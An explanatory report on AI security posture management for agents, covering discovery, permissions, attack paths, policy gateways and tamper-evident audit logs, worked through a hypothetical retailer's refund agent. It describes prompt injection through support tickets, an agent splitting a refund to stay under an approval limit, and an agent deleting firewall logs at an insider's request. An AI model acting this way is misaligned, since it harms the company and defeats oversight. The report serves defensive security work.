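# AI security posture management: from agent governance evidence to a continuous posture assessment

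## What security posture means for AI agents

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is the practice of continuously finding the AI systems an organisation runs, checking their safeguards and fixing any problems. Security companies have sold AI-SPM products since late 2023, at first for AI models, their training data and the cloud services that host them. The practice now also covers AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as software for looking up a customer or paying out a refund.

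The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *security posture* as the "security status of an enterprise's networks, information, and systems", based on the enterprise's security resources and its capacity to manage its defence and react to change. Those resources include people and policies as well as hardware and software, so a company with faultless settings but nobody to respond to alarms has a weak posture. More simply, posture is the security-relevant state of an organisation's systems and controls at a given time. A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit a stated harm, such as a spending limit on an account. An agent's policy is the set of written rules, often machine-readable, for which actions it may take. Controls are meant to put that policy into effect, but they can fail.

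### Risk, compliance, detection and audit

Posture is easy to confuse with four related ideas. One is risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its size. The same weakness can pose very different risks in different systems. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, an explainer from a cloud security company, gives the example of a misconfigured programming interface, which matters far less on a model still in development than on a live model with access to sensitive data. The control is in the same bad state in both cases, but the possible loss differs.

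Compliance means meeting a particular set of requirements, so it doesn't cover risks that those requirements leave out. A retailer could fully comply with a payment standard written before it deployed its first agent and still have a poor security posture, because its new support agent has credentials for the whole customer database.

Threat detection looks for attacks in progress, whereas a posture assessment looks for the openings an attack would use. If anyone on the internet can read a company's storage account, the company has a posture problem even if nobody does. A detection tool would raise an alert when a stranger starts downloading the files. Vendors often sell the two together, as Microsoft does with the product it describes in *The 5 generative AI security threats you need to know about* (2025).

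An audit examines a system at one point in time. If an auditor approves an agent's permissions on 1 March and a developer gives the agent a new tool on 2 March, the audit report is still correct about 1 March, but nobody has assessed the agent that is now running. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) base their case for continuous assurance on this weakness. They argue that cybersecurity has already moved from periodic checklists to continuous posture management, that the assurance of AI systems has not, and that there are too few auditors to review each short-lived agent. Audits still have the advantage of independence, because a company usually runs its posture tools on itself.

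### From configuration checks to AI-SPM

Automated posture assessment grew out of the need to confirm that thousands of computers have the settings a security guide prescribes. NIST's answer was the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of standard formats for security checks. According to an early NIST report on the programme, one SCAP language, XCCDF, mainly maps written requirements to technical checks, while another, OVAL, mainly maps each check to the low-level details of carrying it out. For example, a general requirement about authentication could become a check on password length, and then an instruction for reading that setting on a given operating system. SCAP thus gave posture management its first component, a written rule that software can test in the same way on every machine.

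The White House's Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to use SCAP-capable products when they checked desktop computers against a standard federal configuration, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases guide to security automation protocol* (2010). Because agencies would depend on the scanners, NIST also set up a programme in which independent laboratories test whether a scanning tool reads the official checks accurately. Route Fifty's *Getting the most out of automated IT security management* (2012) listed continuous monitoring of settings and vulnerabilities among the uses of SCAP, along with "determining the security posture of systems". SCAP had begun as a way to verify a configuration and had become a way to monitor it continuously, a practice NIST covers at length in its Special Publication 800-137.

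Cloud computing then made lists of machines unreliable, because a developer can create a server or a storage account in minutes without telling anyone. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) therefore starts with discovery. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?*, another vendor's explainer, lists CSPM's core functions: continuously inventorying everything in the cloud account, comparing access rules and encryption settings with benchmarks, monitoring for changes that introduce new risk, and automatically repairing insecure settings. CSPM added the inventory and the repair to the older practice of checking and rechecking.

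Wiz extended this approach to AI in November 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) reported the launch the same day. Wiz said it was worried about "shadow AI", AI services that staff introduce without the security team's knowledge. Its launch post described an inventory of AI services and software libraries, and checks for faults such as an unencrypted model endpoint or a data scientist's notebook with a public internet address. The product also searched for sensitive training data and mapped attack paths, the chains of weaknesses by which an intruder could reach that data. Wiz says it coined the term AI-SPM, which other vendors quickly adopted. CrowdStrike had published an explainer, Raveh's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) Explained* (2024), by September 2024, and Palo Alto Networks launched a product in *Announcing Prisma Cloud AI-SPM*.

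An example from Cato Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* shows what AI-SPM adds to earlier tools. A CSPM tool may flag a storage location that too many people can write to. A data security posture management (DSPM) tool, which tracks sensitive data, may flag that the same location holds customer records. AI-SPM adds whether a model trains on those records or could reveal them in its answers. This information describes what a resource is for, but not yet what an AI system does. None of the features in Wiz's launch post recorded an AI system's actions.

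### Where the definitions disagree

Most published definitions of AI-SPM come from companies that sell it, and they differ in how they treat an AI system's behaviour while it is running. Wiz defines AI-SPM as discovering, monitoring and fixing risks in AI models, pipelines, datasets and services, and its examples mostly concern configuration and access: exposed model weights, service accounts with too many permissions, interfaces open to the wrong people. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?*, which the company updated in September 2026, has a similar focus, emphasising where AI resources are, who can reach them and how excessive permissions create attack paths. Microsoft likewise places AI-SPM inside its cloud posture product.

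Palo Alto Networks uses a broader definition, which includes continuously monitoring users' prompts to a model to detect misuse and scanning the model's outputs for sensitive data. By the distinction drawn above, much of this is threat detection rather than posture management.

Etay Maor, an executive at the network security company Cato Networks, goes further in SecurityWeek's *Will AI-SPM Become the Standard Security Layer for Safe AI Adoption?*, where he describes AI-SPM as cleaning up risky inputs, blocking unsafe ones and enforcing detailed controls on an agent's actions. Cato's own explainer instead emphasises a loop of discovering, assessing, prioritising and fixing problems, with most repairs made through existing workflows. It also advises readers to treat the term as "a practical operating model rather than a rigid standard", since vendors define its scope differently.

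In *What Is AI-SPM?*, Shauli Rozen, who heads the security company ARMO, argues that the term is confusing because it covers three kinds of work: keeping track of models and other AI components, checking what each agent can reach, and comparing what each agent does with what its configuration permits (Rozen, 2026). Products cover whichever kind their existing instruments can measure. A scanner that reads cloud settings can detect permissions, but detecting behaviour requires a sensor on the running system. Rozen argues for including behaviour with the example of two agents that have identical write access to a production database. One only ever writes to two tables, while the other writes to six. A tool that checks only configuration produces the same finding for both.

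Rozen's company sells runtime sensors, and he gives no measurements to support his claim that most AI-specific risk lies in the gap between permitted and actual behaviour. The comparison of the two agents still shows that configuration data is not enough to distinguish the two cases. That finding does not depend on how common the problem is.

In this report, AI-SPM means continuously finding AI systems, assessing their exposure and controls, and correcting problems. It includes evidence of runtime behaviour but not the blocking of individual actions. For example, software that stops a forbidden payment is a control, and AI-SPM assesses whether that control works. Maor uses the term more broadly to cover both blocking and assessment, so a product that does both is assessing its own controls.

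### What an agent adds

The settings and code of much conventional software largely determine its behaviour. As Rozen puts it, an agent's configuration only bounds what it does. Within those bounds, a language model chooses each step based on the text it is given, which may include a customer's email or a stranger's web page. In prompt injection, attackers place instructions in text the model will read, and the model may follow them instead of its operator's. The difference from older software is one of degree, since attackers have long inserted database commands through web forms. But a programmer can trace that kind of fault to a line of code and repair it, whereas nobody can tell from an agent's settings how it will respond to new input.

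Tools let a model's choices take effect in other systems. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a proposal for learning access rules for agents, describes agents as systems that start whole sequences of tool calls and make context-dependent decisions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that this changes the main security risk. For two decades, companies guarded boundaries with firewalls and access checks that decided whether data or a request could cross. An agent acts under authority that the company has delegated to it, so it may well be entitled to cross. The main danger is then that its series of decisions and actions changes the company's processes in ways the company never authorised, and a check on each crossing can miss those changes.

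An agent also needs credentials to act. These are the passwords or digital keys that other systems accept as proof of identity. A key on its own generally works for any program that holds it, so restrictions on the agent don't limit a second program that has a copy of its key. Anyone who steals the key gains whatever powers the company gave the agent.

Configuration still matters. An agent with no payment tool and no way to obtain a payment credential cannot send money, even if it reads a malicious email containing instructions to do so. Permissions limit what can go wrong, but within those limits an assessor needs to know what the agent did and whether the controls on it worked.

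### The refund agent

Cato Networks gives the example of an agent that can read support tickets, query customer records and send messages outside the company, all without human approval. In a similar hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a refund agent with tools for reading tickets, looking up customers, issuing refunds and sending emails. The retailer requires staff approval for refunds above $200. The control is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each attempted call against this policy. In one month, the gateway records 10,000 allowed calls, 240 denied calls and 60 calls escalated to a person. During the same month, a script that uses the same payment credential as the agent makes 2,500 calls that bypass the gateway.

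Suppose a customer asks for a $900 refund. The agent could refuse, attempt a single $900 refund that the gateway would hold for approval, or issue five $180 refunds, each under the limit. Unless the policy also caps the total, the same configuration allows all three, and someone who reads only the settings can't tell which one the agent took.

To assess risk from that month's activity, an assessor starts with an inventory of the agent, its four tools, its credential and everything else that uses the credential, including the script. When the agent attempts a call, the gateway makes a runtime decision to allow it, deny it, escalate it to a person or allow it with a warning. The enforcement point is the place in the software where the call then stops or goes through. The gateway's log entry about the decision is a record. A record becomes evidence when it bears on a stated claim about a control,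 such as that no refund above $200 went out without approval.

The assessor uses the evidence to reach a finding of pass, fail or unknown on each control, then combines the findings into a posture assessment of the agent or the whole company. A mistake early in this chain carries through to the end. If the inventory omits the script, the gateway's 10,300 records may support a pass for the approval rule even though no one has checked the other 2,500 calls, any of which might have paid out more than $200. The last step is to infer risk, which requires facts that no gateway log contains, such as how often people try to cheat the agent and how much money could leave the account before anyone noticed.

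## Finding the agents and what they can reach

No single method of discovery finds all of a company's agents, so security teams combine several.

### How discovery works

The easiest place to find agents is a registry, a central list where a platform or a developer adds each new agent. Microsoft built Agent 365, its product for managing agents, around one. When it went on general sale in May 2026, Microsoft (2026) also previewed a feature that imports the agents a company has built on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A registry can be accurate about the agents on it, because the details come from the platforms that run them, but it misses any agent that nobody registered. Microsoft says many of the agents that employees install on their own computers or adopt as online services are unmanaged.

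Cloud scans look for running services, whether or not anyone registered them. Microsoft's scanner covers AI platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own Foundry. It could easily miss an agent that runs on an ordinary rented server and sends its prompts to a model elsewhere, since that agent looks like any other program. A cloud scan also can't detect agents on employees' laptops, so Microsoft added a search of Windows computers. That search started with one popular agent, OpenClaw, and was due to expand to others such as Claude Code.

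Code repositories can reveal agents before they go live. Microsoft's documentation page *AI security posture management* describes scans of source code and packaged programs for faults in AI libraries such as LangChain, which developers use to build agents. Finding LangChain suggests that an agent exists but doesn't prove it, because developers sometimes install libraries that no program loads. A repository scan also misses agents that staff assemble in a visual editor without writing code.

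Identity logs record which account signed in to which system, so they can reveal an agent that has its own account. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords or run agents under their own user accounts, in which case the agent's activity looks like the employee's in the log. Network traffic can expose some of these agents. For example, if a laptop contacts a model provider every few seconds all night, a person probably isn't typing the requests. However, traffic alone rarely shows what the agent is doing.

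Agents run by outside suppliers are harder to find because they may work entirely in the supplier's cloud, where the customer's scanners have no access. The customer can see the account or key it gave the supplier and the requests made with it, but not the agent's model, instructions or other tools. Some suppliers, including Zendesk, have set up their agents to report to Agent 365. For the rest, the customer has to ask the supplier, ideally before signing the contract.

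Even if they worked perfectly, the methods above would miss the script that shares the refund agent's payment credential, because they search for AI systems and the script contains no language model. To find it, the retailer has to start from the credential and compare the payment company's log with the gateway's. The 2,500 calls that appear only in the payment company's log show that something other than the agent is using the credential.

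### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the models and data that an AI system depends on. If researchers find a flaw in a library or a model, a company can search its bills of materials for every agent that uses it.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the company's security portal, Defender, shows each agent's description, version, publication status, creation time, model and tools, as well as the channels through which people reach it. It also lists the agent's MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

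The invented refund agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Handles customers' refund requests |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Status | Live |
| Model | Language model hosted by an outside supplier, fixed to one version |
| Instructions | Standing prompt written by the support team, latest version |
| Tools | Read a ticket, look up a customer, issue a refund, send an email |
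| Data | Support tickets written by customers, and the customer database |
| Software | Agent framework and its libraries, with version numbers |
| Identity | Its own account for tickets, customer records and email; a long-lived key for the payment service |
| What the payment key permits | Refunds, and payouts to any account |
| Other users of the key | A script with no known owner |
| Controls | Gateway check on each tool call; staff approval for refunds above $200 |

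The entry lists the agent's model, instructions, tools, data and software, which are the components a narrow bill of materials would cover. It also lists identities, permissions and controls because an assessor needs to know what the agent can do with those components. Software can fill in many of the fields, but someone at the retailer has to name the owner and find out what the script is for.

The entry can become outdated even if nobody at the company edits the agent. Rozen (2026), in *Runtime-Informed Posture*, points out that an MCP server can offer a different set of tools each time an agent reconnects. If an outside supplier runs the server, the agent might gain a new tool without any change to its own settings.

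### Granted, effective and used permissions

An agent's granted permissions are the ones in its own settings. Its effective permissions are everything other systems would let it do, including through rights it inherits. For example, if an administrator adds an agent's account to a group that can export the customer database, the agent can export it too, even though that permission isn't in its settings. Its used permissions are those it has exercised over some period.

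The refund agent's settings grant it a tool that returns money to the card that paid for an order. The tool signs in to the payment service with a key that also permits payouts to any account, so the service would accept a request to pay a stranger. The agent can't make that request, but only because the refund tool has no field for a destination account. If a developer adds one, or gives the agent a tool that can read the key and run code, the agent will be able to pay strangers even if nobody changes its rights at the payment service.

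The script doesn't go through the refund tool, so it can already make such payouts. The payment service can't distinguish the script from the agent because both use the same key.

A "latent capability", in Rozen's terms, is a permission that an agent has but never uses, and "hidden effective scope" is access that the agent's own settings don't show. A company can usually delete an unused permission from the agent's settings, but editing those settings doesn't remove access that comes from elsewhere. If the retailer took the refund tool away from the agent, for example, the key would still permit payouts to any account. The retailer needs to give the agent a new key that permits only refunds, give the script its own key with the rights it needs, and cancel the old key.

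Companies often use activity logs to decide which permissions to remove, but an agent may still need a permission it hasn't used. Rozen estimates that learning an agent's routine behaviour takes 7 to 14 days, and longer if the agent also has monthly or quarterly jobs. Shared keys make usage data even less reliable. If an agent shares a key with a script that sometimes makes payouts, the log will show that the key was used for payouts. A tool that removes unused permissions will then keep the payout permission, even though the agent has never used it.

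### Official guidance on identity and least privilege

Security agencies in five countries jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which addresses these problems. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), co-wrote the guidance and announced its release on 1 May. The agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

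This last rule makes discovery less critical, because an agent that nobody registered can't get into the company's systems. But the rule works only where those systems check the registry, and it wouldn't stop the retailer's script, which uses a registered key. The retailer also has to follow the advice on separate identities, so that each key belongs to one program.

The guidance also calls for least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when a job is done, and checking permission for each request. To show the danger of checking only at start-up, they describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the company added without a proper review. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received earlier, and the attacker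 moves from it to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The retailer's refund agent reads customer records and moves money, so by that standard the retailer should probably not have deployed it in this form.

NIST has been more tentative. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The draft lists existing standards that might suit agents, including OAuth, which lets one program act for a user with limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities they can prove. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last longer than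 a single task, and how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable".

The refund agent suggests a partial answer to that last question. Nobody can predict which tickets will lead to a refund, but the retailer knows in advance that the agent never needs to pay a stranger, so it can rule out payouts. A research agent that might need almost any document in the company is much harder to restrict this way.

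The NCCoE paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it offers little help with a customer's shopping agent that contacts the retailer. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing by one of the paper's authors (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description as a later step. The practice guide that the centre hopes to produce is therefore some way off.

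### Attack path analysis

Attack path analysis searches a graph for chains of weaknesses. The points in the graph, called nodes, represent things an attacker could reach or use, such as servers, keys or agents. The lines joining them, called edges, represent ways to get from one node to the next. For example, an edge joins a server to a key if anyone who controls the server can read the key.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender first builds the graph from data such as the company's inventory, network connections, permissions and known vulnerabilities. It then looks for entry points that an outsider could exploit, such as a vulnerable server open to the internet, and scans them to confirm that they are reachable from outside. From each entry point, it follows the edges through the company's systems until it reaches a critical target, such as a database of sensitive records. Finally,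 it ranks the resulting paths by factors such as internet exposure, permissions and how far an attacker could move between systems. The algorithm is proprietary, so customers can't fully check why one path ranks above another.

An assessor could draw two paths to the retailer's money. In the first, an attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions, the agent follows them, and the refund tool pays out. Anyone can submit a ticket, but the gateway limits each refund to $200 unless a staff member approves more. In the second, the attacker breaks into the server that runs the script, copies the payment key and orders payouts to any account. This path is harder to start but has no $200 limit.

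The retailer could weaken the second path by limiting the script's key to refunds, if that is all the script needs. Defender would show this path only if outsiders could reach the server, because Microsoft's analysis covers only paths that begin outside the organisation. A dishonest employee with access to the server could use the key even if outsiders could not. In a similar example from the joint guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them.

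The path through the support ticket also depends on the model following a malicious instruction, which it may do on one attempt and not on the next, whereas a key on a server either works or doesn't. The graph can show that the agent reads text from strangers and can issue refunds, but not how often a stranger would succeed in getting a refund.

### How Microsoft Defender treats agents

At its Ignite conference in 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of posture management for agents built on its Foundry platform. In a later blog post, Microsoft explained how Defender looks for agents at risk of indirect prompt injection, which it abbreviates to XPIA. In this kind of attack, the attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page or an email, instead of giving them to the model directly.

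Defender examines which tools an agent has, how it is configured and how much harm misuse could do. It gives agents with elevated exposure a "risk factor" label, which helps security teams decide what to fix first. The refund agent would be a strong candidate for this label, since it reads text from strangers and can send money and email people outside the company. An agent that reads the same tickets but can only sort them into folders would probably be less urgent.

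Microsoft Defender's recommendations for an exposed agent depend on the agent's other risk factors. If the agent lacks adequate guardrails, which are filters that try to catch malicious instructions or harmful output, Defender recommends adding them. If the agent also acts with high autonomy, Defender recommends adding human approval. Microsoft's reference list includes a high-severity preview recommendation that exposed Foundry agents should require a user's approval for actions through MCP tools.

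How well this works depends on how many requests people have to review. The refund agent's staff receive 60 a month, about two a day. If they also had to approve the 10,000 calls the gateway currently allows each month, they would face about 335 a day. NIST's post warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The retailer would do better to require approval only for the tools that can do serious damage.

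Defender also looks for coordinator agents, which direct other agents. An attacker who controls one may gain control of all the agents under it. In one of Microsoft's examples, an attack path runs from an internet-facing API to a coordinator agent. Another path leads to an agent connected to sensitive data, and Defender shows where the data is stored and how to close the path. This can be especially useful because theft through an agent may look like its normal activity.

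Microsoft's post overstates the protection when it says that a properly hardened agent "will prevent escalation" even if an attacker manages to manipulate it. It reports no tests of whether the agents Defender flags are easier to attack, or of how much its recommendations help. The joint guidance is more cautious, saying that filters and other controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable because they still apply after an attacker has manipulated the model.

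The retailer's assessor now knows that anyone with the payment key could send money to any account, and that a malicious ticket might cause the agent to issue refunds. To find out whether either has happened, the assessor needs records of what the agent and the script did.

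## How a runtime decision becomes a record

A customer writes to the invented retailer about a damaged coat and asks for $350 back. The refund agent reads the ticket and looks up the customer. Its language model then produces structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. This text is only a request for other software to run the tool, so no money has moved yet.

The gateway intercepts the request and checks it against the retailer's policy. Refunds above $200 need approval, so the gateway holds the call and alerts the support team. Half an hour later, an employee named Dana approves the refund. The gateway sends the call to the payment service, which accepts it and returns a reference number. A good log would have an entry for each step:

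| Time | Step | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | Request | Refund agent; issue a refund; order 5512; $350 |
| 10:02:14 | Policy check | Decision: escalate; rule: refunds above $200; policy version 12 |
| 10:31:40 | Human approval | Approved by Dana; order 5512; $350 |
| 10:31:41 | Execution | Call sent to the payment service; accepted; reference R-881 |

As the gateway stores each entry, it adds a unique ID and a trace ID. All four entries share the same trace ID, so an assessor can find them together. The refund counts only once in the month's totals, as one of the 60 escalated calls.

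Dana's approval should apply only to the refund she saw. If the agent could change the amount while the call was waiting, her approval of $350 might release $3,500. The gateway can prevent this by storing the original call and sending that exact call to the payment service.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers distinguish the enforcement point from the decision point, which is the software that evaluates the policy. The retailer's gateway might contain both. Separating the two functions lets a company apply one policy to many agents and change a limit without rewriting the agents.

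*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that handles each tool call in three steps. First, software between the agent and its tools turns the call into a short description of who is requesting what action on which resource. A policy engine then compares the description with the rules and returns a verdict. Finally, the software in the middle runs the call or blocks it. The language model has no part in the verdict, so a malicious ticket might change what the agent requests but can't make the policy engine ignore a rule.

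A decision has no effect unless something enforces it. If a developer's code requests a decision and then ignores the answer, the log will show "deny" for a refund that went out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls compliance voluntary when the agent itself consults the policy engine and could skip the step, and enforced when no action can run without passing the check. It argues that only enforced compliance gives guarantees anyone can verify. The retailer enforces its policy on calls that go through the gateway, but the script's calls go straight to the payment service.

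Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* lists four possible decisions: allow, deny, escalate and warn. An escalated call waits for a person, so the log needs a later entry recording that person's decision. A warning only flags the call for review, so a company that changes a rule from "deny" to "warn" no longer blocks the action, even though the rule still appears in the log.

Joshi and colleagues argue that permission sometimes needs to come with a duty. A retailer might allow a large refund on condition that the agent notifies the finance team within an hour. In their prototype, the policy engine attaches the duty to its decision, and another component raises an alarm if the duty isn't met by the deadline. The log then needs one entry for the permission and another for the notice.

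### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A gateway can apply the $200 limit by checking a single call. To catch a $900 refund split into five of $180, it also needs the amounts the agent has already paid.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy *j* as a function that can take such history into account:

π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, and P<sub>i</sub> is its path, the list of steps it has completed in the current task, with their inputs and outputs. s\* is the proposed next action, and Σ is information shared across all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. For most practical rules, the probability is 0 or 1.

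Suppose the retailer requires approval once a customer's refunds exceed $200 in a day. The first $180 refund gets a score of 0. The second would bring the total to $360, so it gets a score of 1 and the gateway holds it. If the customer instead opens five tickets and the agent treats each one as a separate task, each path contains only one refund. The gateway then needs the shared information, Σ, to add them up.

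Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It considers only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, so it can allow or forbid refunds in general. A company could check three of the paper's eight example policies before a task begins, including whether the agent has a registered owner. The other five depend on what happens during the task.

Two of those five can also give scores between 0 and 1. One score rises with the number of steps the agent has taken. The other applies when an agent tries to send data outside the company, and equals the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, divided by the highest level on the scale. If the retailer rates customer records 3 out of 5, an outside email sent after a customer lookup would score 0.6. The policy engine combines the scores of all its policies with the formula

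v = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

If a second policy gave the email a score of 0.5, the combined score would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when the same email triggers both policies. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show whether companies could estimate such probabilities well.

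Rules about paths also affect what a log must contain. Kaptein and colleagues want the same inputs always to produce the same score, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. For the second $180 refund, the auditor would need to know that the agent had already paid $180. If the entry gave only the amount and the decision, the decision would look like a mistake, because $180 is below the limit. The gateway should include in each entry the running total that the rule used, but it doesn't have to copy the whole path.

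### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit is a set of seven open-source packages, including a policy engine that intercepts each agent action before it runs. For agents that use MCP, the toolkit sits between the agent and the servers that provide its tools. Microsoft explains in a post for developers that MCP has no built-in step for checking whether an agent may make a particular call.

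In April, the toolkit evaluated each call separately. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post messages. The agent could read the customer list and post it to a public channel, and the toolkit would allow both steps. Microsoft was working on rules for sequences of actions and suggested limiting the number of tool calls in the meantime. Such a limit might stop the fifth $180 refund, but it would also stop an agent that had good reason to make many calls.

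The audit specification is a draft of version 1.0, while the software has its own version numbers. PyPI's *Framework adapters for the Agent Governance Toolkit* offers version 4.0.0 of one package, and Docs.rs' *agentmesh 4.0.0* labels the Rust edition a public preview. The specification and the installed software may therefore differ, so a company should test what its version records instead of relying on the specification.

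The toolkit's basic audit entry has five required fields: the time, the type of event, the agent's ID, the action and the decision. A reason, the time taken to decide and any additional details are optional. For the $350 refund, a valid entry could therefore look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 |
| Event type | Governance decision |
| Agent ID | Refund agent |
| Action | Issue a refund |
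| Decision | Escalate |

The record doesn't include the refund amount, so an assessor could see that the gateway held a refund but couldn't check whether it had applied the $200 limit correctly. The retailer would have to add the amount and the order number as additional details.

Agent Mesh, the part of the toolkit that handles identity and communication between agents, has a longer entry. It can include the rule that matched, the version of the policy, the person who approved the action, and when the action was authorised and finished. But these fields are all optional, and so is the policy decision itself. The only required fields are the entry's ID, the time, the event type, the agent's ID and the action.

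When the toolkit should log an event, the component involved creates an entry and passes it to every storage destination the company has set up, such as a local file or a central server. If one destination fails, the others still receive the entry. If the company has turned on hash chaining, the toolkit also links the entry to the previous one. Compliance software can later read the stored entries and calculate a grade from them.

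Another tool reconstructs the circumstances of a decision by gathering related entries from the audit log. By default, it searches the five seconds before and after the decision. For the $350 refund, this search would miss Dana's approval, which came half an hour later, so the retailer would need to widen the search window. The default storage period of 90 days could be too short if a customer disputes a refund months later.

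### Two other kinds of log

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine. Microsoft's toolkit can evaluate rules written in OPA's language, Rego. OPA only makes decisions, and the program that queries it enforces them. An entry in OPA's decision log normally includes the input, the policy evaluated, the result and the revision of the policy files. If the gateway included the amount in its query, an assessor could find the $350 in the log and run the rule again.

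However, OPA has no record of what the gateway did with its answer, so evidence of Dana's approval and the payment would have to come from other logs. A Rego rule can return any value its author chooses, including "escalate", so Joshi and colleagues go a little too far in saying that Rego covers only permitting and prohibiting. But some other program still has to alert Dana and wait for her answer.

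OpenTelemetry is a set of open standards for collecting data about how software runs. It represents each operation, such as a model or tool call, as a span with a start and end time. Spans from the same task share a trace ID. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. An engineer can use these traces to find out why a refund took 30 seconds, but timing and model details don't show whether policy allowed the refund. Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, which is enough to measure speed but not to check every refund.

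Microsoft's toolkit can send its audit entries through OpenTelemetry. It puts the decision in a Microsoft-specific field, "agt.audit.decision", which a monitoring tool has to recognise before it can count denials. The specification requires the export to do nothing if the OpenTelemetry software isn't installed, and a warning is optional. A company could therefore be exporting no decisions without knowing it.

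Agents' audit records may eventually share a format. Sato (2026) proposes one in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, but it is a single author's draft and not an adopted standard.

### Hash chaining

A company also needs to know whether anyone has changed its log. Hash chaining helps by making each entry depend on the one before it.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. Microsoft uses SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code. To calculate an entry's hash, the toolkit:

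1. collects nine fields: the entry's ID, time, event type, agent ID, action, resource, additional data, outcome and the previous entry's hash;
2. writes them in JSON, a standard text format, with the field names in alphabetical order and no extra spaces;
3. applies SHA-256 to the text and stores the result as the entry's hash.

In symbols, if F<sub>n</sub> stands for the first eight fields of entry *n*, then

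h<sub>n</sub> = SHA-256(F<sub>n</sub>, h<sub>n−1</sub>)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an empty value in place of the previous hash. The fields' order and spacing are fixed because changing either would produce a different hash, even if the values stayed the same.

Suppose an employee changes the amount of the coat refund from $350 to $150 so that it appears never to have needed approval. The amount is in the additional data, so when the retailer recalculates the entry's hash, the result won't match the stored hash. The employee could replace the stored hash too, but the next entry contains the old hash, so the chain would break there. Deleting an entry from the middle or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

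An employee who can rewrite the whole log can evade this check. Calculating the hashes requires no secret key, so the employee could change the amount and recalculate every later hash to produce a chain that passes. Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, a note on the design, acknowledges that the chain offers no protection against complete replacement. The employee could also delete the most recent entries undetected, because no later entry refers to them.

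The retailer can detect both kinds of tampering if it regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company. A rewritten or shortened log would no longer contain that hash in the same place. Microsoft's specification allows for such a copy, but says that the current preview doesn't make one. The log is therefore tamper-evident at best, not "tamper-proof" as Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* suggests.

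The toolkit also arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left at the top. For a log of 10,300 entries, the retailer could prove that the coat refund is in the log by supplying about 14 hashes, without revealing any other customer's refund. The person checking the proof still needs a trustworthy copy of the top hash.

Version 1.0 of the specification names five fields that aren't part of the hash: the hash of the action's arguments, the approver's identity, the policy version, and the times when the action was authorised and completed. Microsoft left them out so that existing logs would still pass the check, and plans to include them in version 1.1. The list of nine fields also leaves out the policy decision and the rule that matched. Someone could therefore change "deny" to "allow", or replace Dana's name with another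 employee's, without breaking the chain. Until Microsoft changes this, the retailer can copy the decision and the approver's name into the additional data, which the hash does cover.

A valid chain can't show that the log is complete. If an event never enters the log, the entries before and after it link together normally. The script's 2,500 calls never reached the gateway, so the gateway's chain would be valid without them. The specification says that sequential entry IDs help reveal gaps, but it also defines those IDs as random. With random IDs, an assessor can't spot a missing entry the way they could spot a missing 57 between 56 and 58.

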